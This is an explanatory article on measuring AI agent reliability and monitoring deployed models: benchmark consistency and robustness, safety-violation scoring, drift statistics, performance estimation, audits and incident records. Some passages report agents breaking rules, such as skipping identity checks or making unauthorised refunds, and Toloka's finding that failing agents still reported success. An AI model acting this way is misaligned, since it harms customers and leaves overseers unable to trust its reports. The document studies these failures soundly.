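Rephrased instructions hurt performance more. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The ratios on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, while most recent models lost little on τ-bench. The researchers attribute this difference to the airline agent having few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On GAIA, a misreading can start the agent on a different web search, and each later step takes it further off course.

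Some of the loss may come from the test itself, because GPT-4o's rewordings can drop a detail despite instructions to preserve all the information. The cap also lowers the average a little, because it excludes gains from lucky runs above the ordinary success rate but not losses from unlucky ones. The spread between models is still large enough to matter to the shop, whose customers word the same request differently.

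### How often agents break rules, and how badly

An agent can complete a task and still break a rule on the way, for example by changing a booking before it has checked who is asking. GPT-4o therefore read the full record of each run and looked for violations. On τ-bench, these included unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who pressed for an exception. Each violation got a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and the worst one in a task counted:

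safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases with an average severity of 0.7, for a safety score of 1 − 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.55. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases with an average severity of 0.6, for a score of 0.96. GPT-5.5 broke rules a tenth as often, but its violations were nearly as serious, though its average severity comes from only a few cases. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, which is a particular concern when deploying a refund assistant.

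The severity weights are lenient. GPT-4o scored errors from 0 to 10 and was told to give exposed personal data a "high" score of 6 to 8. The researchers then gave scores above 5.5 and up to 8 a medium weight of 0.5, so leaking a customer's details usually counts as a medium error.

Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, its safety score falls from 1 to 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, this drop would lower the overall score by 0.0025. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so gains elsewhere cannot make up for any decline in safety.

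However, the safety score is itself an average, so an assistant that wipes the shop's order records in 1% of cases scores higher (0.99) than one that makes a minor slip in 8% of cases (0.98). The shop would do better to count severe violations separately and set a limit for them.

### Has reliability improved?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose steeply. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The τ-bench results for three models come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

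| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

More than four fifths of the gain in reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 comes from predictability, mostly because the newer model is less overconfident. Robustness had almost no room to improve. Consistency improved a little, but with only 26 tasks, small differences are weak evidence. For example, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency is 0.03 higher than GPT-5.2's, and one or two tasks could account for that.

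Whether these gains are small depends partly on how they are measured. Averaged over both benchmarks, reliability rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cuts the distance to a perfect score by about half. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 80.0%, which cuts the error rate by about three quarters. Measured this way, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

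Rabanser and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own work. If the trend in their draft continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, though they have no data on this yet.

The dashboard also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, this depends on which of the study's two GPT-5.2 settings is used for comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 for reliability, up from 0.72 for GPT-5.2 in the standard setting, though much of that gain reflects GPT-5.2's poor result in the fault test.

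In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none newer than May. It has no results for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 or the other recent models for which developers have published results on resistance to prompt injection. There is little evidence on newer models. The data company Toloka compared two of them in July, and its *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on both single and repeated success. Toloka tested the models at different times and cannot rule out changes in the services behind them. It does not claim that GPT-5.5 is better in general, but the result is a reason to repeat reliability tests after an upgrade.

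In June, Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reported that the best model reliably completed 52% of routine business tasks. When an agent failed, it still reported success, and a retry often produced the same wrong answer. Models from rival companies failed the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells test data and evaluations, so it has an interest in such findings. If these findings hold more widely, many agents resemble assistant A more than assistant B, and formulas that assume independent runs overstate how much a retry can help.

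A second agent that checks the first may help less than expected for the same reason. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors would both miss 1% if their misses were independent, but could both miss 10% if they share blind spots. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents.

### Objections to the framework

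Rabanser and colleagues argue that models need separate reliability measures unless their accuracy is perfect, because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The best systems on GAIA, most of which combine several models, reached 92.36% by June 2026, according to a list by Steel.dev. If the shop's assistant handled 10,000 requests a month at that rate, it would get more than 700 wrong. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which covers a successor to τ-bench, lists a best airline score of 80.0% in November. That score belongs to GPT-5.1, an older model, so it is a poor guide to the newest ones.

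The objection is partly valid for consistency, because at 99% accuracy outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.96, so measuring it adds little. The objection is much weaker for safety, because a single failure in 100 can still delete a database. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue.

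Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that can solve a task in several ways may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues let users change the weights or drop a measure. For refunds, the shop needs the same outcome each time but can ignore changes in the order of steps, unless an auditor has to follow them. However, scores with different weights are not comparable, and a vendor could choose weights that make its product look better. The researchers settled their own list of measures before running their experiments, and the shop could do the same.

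Using GPT-4o as a judge is harder to defend. It is older than most of the models it assessed, and it may miss violations or report some that did not occur. The researchers acknowledge the problem and plan to check the safety measures against human judgement. The damage is limited because safety is not part of the overall score. A company that relies on such a judge can have its staff read a random sample of records, including those in which the judge found nothing wrong.

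The researchers concede that two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. They ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and other software could give different results. Errors in a benchmark can also distort the scores. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability as 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 sound ones. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident. The researchers recommend that companies build tests from their own tasks and data.

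A more basic dispute is over what "reliability" means. Pan and colleagues want AI systems to meet a standard close to NIST's engineering definition, with failure and operating conditions specified. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if its reasoning was unsound. Rabanser and colleagues reply that for general agents, nobody can yet say what counts as a failure or which tasks will come up, so researchers should start with what they can measure.

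A refund assistant can be tested against the stricter standard because the shop knows its refund policy and has records of past requests, so it can define a wrong refund and check for it. By the rule of three, about 3,000 varied requests without a wrong refund would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for similar requests. The requests need to vary because running one request 3,000 times would test the assistant only on that request.

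## Detecting weakness in live traffic before the correct answers arrive

Before release, the shop tests the fraud model on cases whose answers it already knows. In live use, the model scores about 33,000 orders a day, and the shop waits 60 days for the chargebacks. Until then, it can compare new orders with old ones, examine the model's scores, run a second model on the same orders, or have staff investigate some of them. Comparing orders costs almost nothing. Investigating them is expensive, but it is the only one of these methods that gives the shop correct answers.

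### Comparing new orders with old ones

Drift statistics measure how far live data have moved from a reference period, such as the months that supplied the training data. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard in credit scoring. Banks use it because they may wait a year to learn which borrowers default. If q is a category's share of cases in the reference period and p is its share now, then

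PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose the shop sorts its orders by the age of the customer's account:

| Account age | Reference share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over two years | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| One month to two years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Under one month | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The shop would therefore not raise an alarm, even though the share of orders from new accounts has grown by half.

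*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that these limits have no statistical justification, because their error rates depend on the number of categories and the sample size. Even when nothing has changed, PSI averages about (k − 1)/n by chance for k categories and n live orders, if the reference set is much larger. With ten categories and 100 orders, that average is 0.09, and PSI exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. With a million orders, the average is 0.000009, so a change far too large to be due to chance can still be far below the limit. In simulations in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), PSI raised false alarms on nearly all 30 days when daily batches had fewer than about 200 cases.

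*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a rare category can also dominate the index. If a new payment method grows from 0.1% to 4% of the shop's orders, that adds 0.14 to the PSI and sets off an alarm. In the table above, a ten-percentage-point drop in the largest category added only 0.022.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no categories. For every value x, it compares the share of cases at or below x in the two periods, and takes the largest difference:

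D = max |F_now(x) − F_reference(x)|

Accounts under a month old went from 20% of orders to 30%, so D is at least 0.10. With n cases in each period, a D larger than about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. This limit is 0.136 for 200 cases and 0.0019 for a million. A D of 0.10 could easily be chance with 200 cases, but it is about 50 times the limit for the shop's monthly data.

With a million orders, almost any change is statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each category. Here the overlap is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%, which a manager can understand without knowing statistics. Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn against watching only the average score, which may stay the same if one input moves customers towards higher risk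 and another moves them towards lower risk.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Inputs can change without making a model worse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them changed the inputs, but the error rate consistently rose beyond the tolerance only when they moved the digits, which is arguably the mildest distortion to a person.

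A model can also get much worse while its inputs look the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods without using the correct answers. The monitor combined changes in the model's scores, changes in 52 inputs and the model's uncertainty. He added noise to three inputs in one experiment, and in another he left the inputs unchanged but relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate. The table shows the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

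| | Period 1 | Period 3 | Period 5 | Periods in which the monitor reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.142 | – |
| Noise in three inputs | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled | 0.162 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

In period 1, the noise drove the input measure to its worst possible value, although the model did no worse than on the original data. In period 5, relabelling had almost destroyed the F1 score, but the monitor gave exactly the same reading as on the original data. This second result was certain in advance, because the monitor used only inputs and scores and Solozobov had changed neither. It shows that such a monitor cannot detect a change that affects only the labels, but it does not measure how often real fraud leaves the inputs unchanged.

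The shop's new type of fraud, which makes up 500 of a million orders, would be nearly as hard to find this way. Even if all 500 came from new accounts and replaced frauds from the oldest accounts, each group's share of orders would move by only 0.05 of a percentage point. The PSI would be about 0.0000018, slightly less than the average produced by chance with three categories and a million orders. Drift statistics are more useful for detecting broken data feeds, which can change an input for thousands of orders at once.

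### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

The shop can use the model's scores to estimate how many errors it makes. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) treats each score as the probability of fraud, so an approved order with a score of 2% counts as 0.02 missed frauds. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas, which for the shop are:

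- expected frauds caught = sum of the scores of all blocked orders;
- expected frauds missed = sum of the scores of all approved orders;
- expected good orders blocked = sum of (1 − score) over all blocked orders;
- expected good orders approved = sum of (1 − score) over all approved orders.

In an ordinary month, a well-calibrated model would give the 9,475 blocked orders an average score of 47.5% and the 990,525 approved orders an average of 0.05%. The scores add up to about 4,500 frauds caught and 500 missed, so the estimated recall is 90%. The shop can calculate this at the end of the month without waiting for chargebacks.

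The accuracy of the estimate depends on the calibration. When the new type of fraud appears, 400 fraudulent orders of this type pass because the model gives them low fraud scores. If those scores are also around 0.05%, the orders add only 0.2 to the expected number of missed frauds. The estimated recall stays close to 90%, while the true recall is 83%.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) does not need scores that are true probabilities. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, describe two steps:

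1. On labelled cases from the original data, find the confidence level t for which the share of cases below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On live data, use the share of cases below t as the estimated error rate.

For example, if a model is wrong in 8% of labelled cases, and its confidence is below 0.71 in 8% of all labelled cases, then the threshold t is 0.71. If 13% of live cases fall below 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 87%. In tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But ATC also assumes that the model becomes less confident when it makes more errors.

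Some models' average confidence can be a poor estimate of their accuracy. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a language model predicted what users in Luxembourg would like online and was right 53.6% of the time, little better than chance. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong. Averaging its confidence over all cases would give an estimated accuracy of about 74%, 20 points too high.

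Rare classes add a further problem because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class. They tested several estimation methods on three image classification tasks under 197 kinds of shift. Each method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4 to 10 points without the adjustment and 3 to 10 with it. For recall, the average error fell from 20 points to 15. These tests used images rather than order records, so the shop's errors could be larger or smaller. With an error near 15 points, the shop could not detect a fall in recall from 90% to 83%.

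### The same inputs can mean different amounts of fraud

Better methods cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose 10% of the shop's good orders and 60% of its fraudulent orders are express deliveries, so 10.25% of all orders are express. One month, the express share rises to 10.75%.

Two explanations fit the delivery data exactly. One is covariate shift, in which express orders are as risky as before and the shop should expect about 5,100 frauds instead of 5,000. The other is label shift, in which fraudsters choose express delivery as often as before, so fraud must have risen to 1.5% of orders, or 15,000 frauds, to produce the same express share.

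Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the model or the kind of shift, nobody can determine accuracy on new data from the inputs alone, however many there are. A method that is correct under covariate shift gives a wrong answer under label shift, and vice versa. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for performance within each class. More unlabelled data describe the inputs more precisely but do not show how the correct answers are distributed among them.

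A method is therefore useful in practice if its assumption holds often enough. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), a newer method for estimating errors and separating harmful shifts from harmless ones, did 30% to 70% better than its rivals in its own tests, with the largest gains under the more harmful shifts. A company could test such a method on past data by estimating last year's recall month by month and comparing the estimates with the chargebacks that came in later. Naveed and colleagues list validating such substitute measures as one of six directions for future work.

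### Disagreement between models

The shop can also compare its model with a second one, trained on other data or built differently. If the two models suddenly disagree about many more orders, at least one of them is making more mistakes. Solozobov expects fewer false alarms from this comparison than from drift statistics, because two models usually still agree after a harmless shift, but he did not include it in his experiment.

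Suppose the models normally disagree on 10,000 orders a month, and the second one flags half of the 400 new frauds that the first one approves. Disagreements then rise to 10,200. Chance typically moves the count by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so the rise is noticeable but not conclusive. Normal changes in the mix of orders could easily cause a rise of the same size.

If both models learned from the same past orders, they may both miss the new fraud, in which case they will not disagree more often. A second model also costs money to train and run. Its main benefit for the shop may be a short list of orders for investigators to check first.

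### Auditing a sample of orders

An audit provides correct answers within days. In the simplest version, staff pick approved orders at random and contact the customers. A sample of 1,000 orders is too small to tell an ordinary month from the one with 850 missed frauds. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop would need to audit about 30,000 orders.

If investigators mistake one good order in 1,000 for fraud, most of the orders they label as fraud in the random audit will be good ones.

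The shop can find more fraud by auditing the orders most likely to be fraudulent. Suppose it audits the 20,000 approved orders that the second model scores as most suspicious. In an ordinary month, they include 300 of the 500 missed frauds. In the bad month, they include 270 of the 450 familiar missed frauds. If the second model detects three quarters of the new type, they also include 300 of the 400 new ones.

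| Expected frauds in an audit of 1,000 approved orders | Ordinary month | Bad month, second model recognises most new frauds | Bad month, second model recognises none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all approved orders | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random sample of the suspicious slice | 15 | 28.5 | 13.5 |

If the shop raises an alarm when it finds 23 or more frauds in the slice, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary months and detect the bad month 87% of the time, on the same budget as the random audit. But if the second model recognises none of the new frauds, the audit will find fewer frauds than usual, because the new type has replaced some of the familiar ones.

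The shop should therefore keep part of its budget for all the other orders. If it audits 800 orders from the slice and 200 from the remaining 970,525, it has to weight the results by how many orders each audited one represents:

estimated missed frauds = 25 × (frauds found in the slice) + 4,853 × (frauds found elsewhere)

Finding twelve frauds in the slice and none elsewhere gives an estimate of 300, although the true number is 500. One fraud elsewhere would raise the estimate to over 5,000. This weighted total is right on average but varies far too much to use each month. The count in the slice works better as an alarm, and staff should examine any fraud found elsewhere individually, since it may belong to a type that neither model detects.

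The shop could learn about customers the model wrongly turned away by letting through a random 1% of blocked orders, about 95 a month. Audits of approved orders do not cover these customers. About 45 of the 95 orders would be fraudulent and would cost the shop $4,500 in chargebacks. The results would give the shop an estimate of the model's precision that does not depend on the model's decisions.

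### Combining a few checked cases with many automatic ones

Audits go further when a second system also grades every case. The shop's refund assistant handles 10,000 requests a month. Suppose staff check 200 of them and find errors in 8%, while another language model grades all of them. It reports errors in 5% of the 200 that staff checked and in 6% of the other 9,800. On the checked cases it reported 3 points too few, so the shop adds 3 points to its figure for the rest:

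estimated error rate = 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%

Prediction-powered inference uses staff checks on a sample of requests to correct the bias of an automatic grader. If staff choose 200 requests at random, the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, and a good grader makes it more precise. If the staff and the grader disagreed about 8 of the 200 requests, the margin of error would be about ±2.8 points, compared with ±3.8 from the staff's checks alone. Staff would have to check about 370 requests to get the same precision without the grader.

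The method helps less with rare events. In a random audit of 1,000 approved orders, the correction would depend on whether the sample happened to contain no frauds or one.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases when nothing is wrong. If the shop runs one every day on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If it tests 50 inputs separately each day, it should expect two or three false alarms a day. If it adds each day's data to a growing total and retests the total, the results are less independent, but the chance of at least one false alarm still rises with every test. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared monitoring methods and found that repeated t-tests without a correction far exceeded the intended 5% false alarm rate.

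The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among all the tests, so each of 30 daily tests has a false alarm probability of only 0.17%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that the correction consistently reduced false alarms from statistical tests but also made the tests less sensitive to real drift. When monitoring many inputs, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* instead uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

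A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small excesses over time, so that several slightly bad weeks can together raise an alarm:

S_new = max(0, S_old + result − allowance)

Suppose the shop audits 250 orders from the suspicious slice each week and normally finds an average of 3.75 frauds. It sets both the allowance and the alarm threshold at 5. If it finds 7, 4, 7 and 7 frauds over four weeks, the running sum goes to 2, 1, 3 and 5, which triggers the alarm in the fourth week. Seven frauds in a single week would not stand out, since about 9% of ordinary weeks have at least that many. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, CUSUM methods roughly kept to the intended 5% rate.

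A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to watch for growing unfairness between groups of patients in models that predict medical risk. At one setting, it detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients, but also gave 27 false alarms. A higher setting removed the false alarms in one group of hospital data but delayed detection. The paper does not recommend a default setting. A company should decide how many false alarms it can accept, then set the level using its own data from a period without problems.

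### Alarms that remain valid however often the shop looks

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that a company can check after every case. They argue that an alarm should mean the model has become worse by an amount that matters, whatever has happened to the inputs. The test works as follows:

1. Estimate the model's error rate on labelled cases from before release and calculate an upper bound for it.
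2. As correct answers for live cases come in, calculate a lower bound for the live error rate.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance.

In one simulation, 1,000 labelled cases gave an upper bound on the error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate, and the tolerance added another 5 points. If the estimated error rate was 10%, the test would raise an alarm once the lower confidence bound on the live error rate rose above about 17.5%.

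An ordinary lower bound is valid for one look at a fixed sample size. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times together, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. Some of these bounds come from the mathematics of betting. Imagine that the shop accepts an error rate of 10% for its refund assistant, and that a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is higher. Each wrong refund multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of 10%, the game is fair:

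0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

In a fair or losing game, a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The shop can therefore check the balance after every refund and raise an alarm at $20, with a total false alarm risk of at most 5%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the balance typically reaches $20 after about 70 checked refunds. If it rises only to 12%, reaching $20 would take about 1,400 checked refunds, even with the best bet size.

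The test needs correct answers, though they may arrive late or only for some cases. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and raises an alarm when significantly more live cases have a high estimated error. Monitoring can then start on the first day, but the estimates, like CBPE, can fail when a model is confidently wrong.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the test with prediction-powered inference. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images. At each step, the monitor received one image with its correct label and 15 labelled by a larger model. In a second experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200.

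| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passes the limit | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with true and automatic labels | about step 760 | about step 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | about step 800 | about step 530 |

The automatic labels shortened the delay by 20% for images and 12% for questions. A monitor that used no true labels gave no alarm during the image experiment. Labelling with a more capable model, GPT-4.1, helped, and the alarm for the language model came at about step 450.

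The delays are still long. Zhang and colleagues monitor the average error since the start, so earlier good results hide a recent decline. The questions had been harder for 80 steps before the average passed the limit. The researchers also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a company that wants fewer would have to wait longer or check more cases at each step.

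## Measuring how fast a failure is found and repaired

With the new type of fraud, the model misses 350 more frauds a month, worth $35,000, until the shop repairs it. The shop loses about $70,000 if it waits 60 days for the chargebacks and then repairs the model immediately, but about $2,300 if it finds and repairs the fault in two days. The robustness ratio is the same in both cases because the model is equally weak.

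### Recovery times and total shortfall

Three measures start when a failure begins. Time to detect ends when a monitor or a person notices the failure. Time to mitigate ends when staff restore acceptable service, perhaps with a temporary fix, and time to full recovery ends when performance is back to normal. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, track the first two for Microsoft's language model servers, along with the time from detection to diagnosis.

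The total shortfall is the gap between normal and actual performance, added up over the failure:

total shortfall = ∫ (normal performance − actual performance) dt

Suppose the feed that supplies account ages breaks at midnight, and recall falls from 90% to 30%. An alarm goes off at 6 a.m. At noon, staff replace the model with simple rules that catch 60% of fraud, and two days later engineers repair the feed. The time to detect is 6 hours, the time to mitigate 12 hours and the time to full recovery 60 hours.

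| | Recall | Extra missed frauds per day | Days | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken model | 30% | 100 | 0.5 | 50 frauds |
| Simple rules | 60% | 50 | 2 | 100 frauds |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 150 frauds ($15,000) |

Without the rules, the shortfall would have been 250 frauds. But if the rules block 1% of good orders instead of 0.5%, the shop loses about 330 sales in those two days, so it has to calculate the shortfall in sales as well.

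The measure comes from earthquake research. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) credits Bruneau and colleagues with adding up the loss of service from the disruption to full recovery. However, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) warn in *RESMETRIC* that a deep, short drop can have the same area as a shallow, long one. For example, if recall is normally 90%, a drop to 0% for one day and a drop to 87% for 30 days both give a loss of 90 percentage-point days. Their software therefore also reports the lowest performance, the time below a threshold and the level after recovery.

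The total also depends on when the failure starts and ends. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, point out that results vary when different analysts mark the stages by hand. They trained models to mark the stages automatically, using simulated failures of wireless networks. The best models' estimates of overall resilience were off by less than 1% on those networks and by 2% to 10% on a simulated airport.

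Automatic marking can also be misleading. Koenig and colleagues compared four systems that classify gases, and the one that scored highest for improving from one disruption to the next had never been retrained and was always below the 80% accuracy threshold. The shop should define recovery itself in advance, for example as recall staying within one point of normal for a week. It can't use chargebacks to judge recovery, because they stay high for 60 days after the repair.

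### How fast can the shop detect a failure?

Auditing 1,000 suspicious orders a month would usually reveal the new fraud after about a month. The repair would take two more days, bringing the shortfall to about $37,000. To get the same evidence in two days, the shop would have to audit 1,000 suspicious orders every two days, or 14,000 more a month. It would then detect the fraud 28 days sooner and save about $33,000. If such a fraud appeared once a year, the shop would pay for 168,000 extra audits a year, which is worthwhile only if an audit costs less than about 19 cents.

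If the new type of fraud spreads quickly and reaches 60% of all fraud, each day of delay costs $7,000 instead of about $1,200. Two days is also a realistic target for a broken feed or a bad release, which can affect thousands of orders at once.

### Checks before a model serves traffic

Meta updates its advertising models continually, and each update produces a new version called a snapshot. Meta's 2024 account of its prediction robustness programme describes a Snapshot Validator that tests every new snapshot on data kept out of training and determines whether it may serve traffic. Meta credits the validator with reducing snapshot corruption by 74% in two years. The validator covers more than 90% of the company's ad-ranking models and, according to Meta, does not slow their updates.

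Meta also reports that better tools for explaining models halved the time it takes to find the causes of prediction problems. One of these tools, HawkEye, starts from an unusual change in a product's KPI and identifies models whose predictions worsened at the same time. Engineers then compare the timing of the decline with the dates of new model snapshots, and trace suspicious inputs back to the data pipelines that produced them.

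Meta published these figures without describing its method, defining a corrupted snapshot, or giving the number of incidents. In an earlier post about HawkEye, Meta reported "order of magnitude improvements" in debugging time, which would normally mean a cut of about 90%. The two figures may cover different kinds of problem, but readers can't check.

The shop could use a similar validator to stop a damaged model. The validator would not stop a model that misses the new fraud, because the test data would contain no examples of that fraud.

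### Gradual rollout, rollback and simpler rules

In a gradual rollout, a new version first serves a small share of the traffic. Suppose an update to the fraud model blocks 5% of good orders instead of 0.5%. It would turn away about 1,500 more honest customers a day if released to everyone, but only about 15 more if released to 1% of the traffic. Blocked orders in that 1% would rise from the normal three or so a day to about 18, so the shop could restore the previous version automatically after more than ten in a day. This limit would catch the fault on the first day about 97% of the time and cause a false alarm about once in 2,000 days.

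The same rollout would not reveal an update that misses 350 more frauds a month. A 1% group would contain only three or four of those frauds, and the shop would not hear about them for 60 days.

Rolling back to the previous version is fast because engineers don't need to know what caused the failure. Even so, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025. Meta warns that an outdated model can cause other problems that get worse over time. Rollback also works only if the company's own change caused the failure, so it wouldn't help the shop, whose previous model would miss the new fraud too.

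If no earlier version of the model works, the shop can switch to simpler rules. It should measure how much fraud those rules catch before it needs them, because switching to rules that catch 60% helps when the model catches 30% but makes detection worse when the model still catches 83%.

### Incident records at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services.

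| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so their monitoring may have improved since. Staff resolved incidents faster when monitors detected them, partly because the alarms often included a link to a troubleshooting guide. Familiar problems are probably more likely to have a guide, so writing more guides may help less than this comparison suggests.

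Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They used rollback in 15.2%. Chen and colleagues explain that on-call engineers prefer quick fixes and leave the lasting repair for later.

Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 and found that monitors detected 74% of them. The study lists all 156 under an error code, so we can infer little from this figure about failures in which a model returns a normal-looking wrong answer. A quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and more than 49 hours in May. Repairs that required new code or settings took longest, while restarting machines or redirecting traffic was faster. In 48% of incidents, staff only watched until the problem went away.

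Companies often summarise such records as a mean time to recovery. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that this mean is a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends, because incidents are few and their lengths vary widely. If nine incidents last 2 hours each and a tenth lasts 400, the mean is 42 hours, but without the tenth it is 2. In a talk, de Vesine and Luck of the software company Datadog also warned of "perverse incentives". For example, a team could lower its mean by recording more trivial incidents. With only a few serious failures a year, the shop can list each one with its times and total shortfall.

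### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes overlapping faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A routing fault starts sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers |
| August 25–26 | Two more faults begin; one occasionally puts Thai or Chinese characters into English answers |
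| August 29 | A routine change in how traffic is distributed makes the routing fault worse, and complaints rise sharply |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 2 | Anthropic rolls back the change that caused the stray characters |
| September 4 | It releases a fix for the routing fault and starts rolling back the third fault |
| September 16 | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud |

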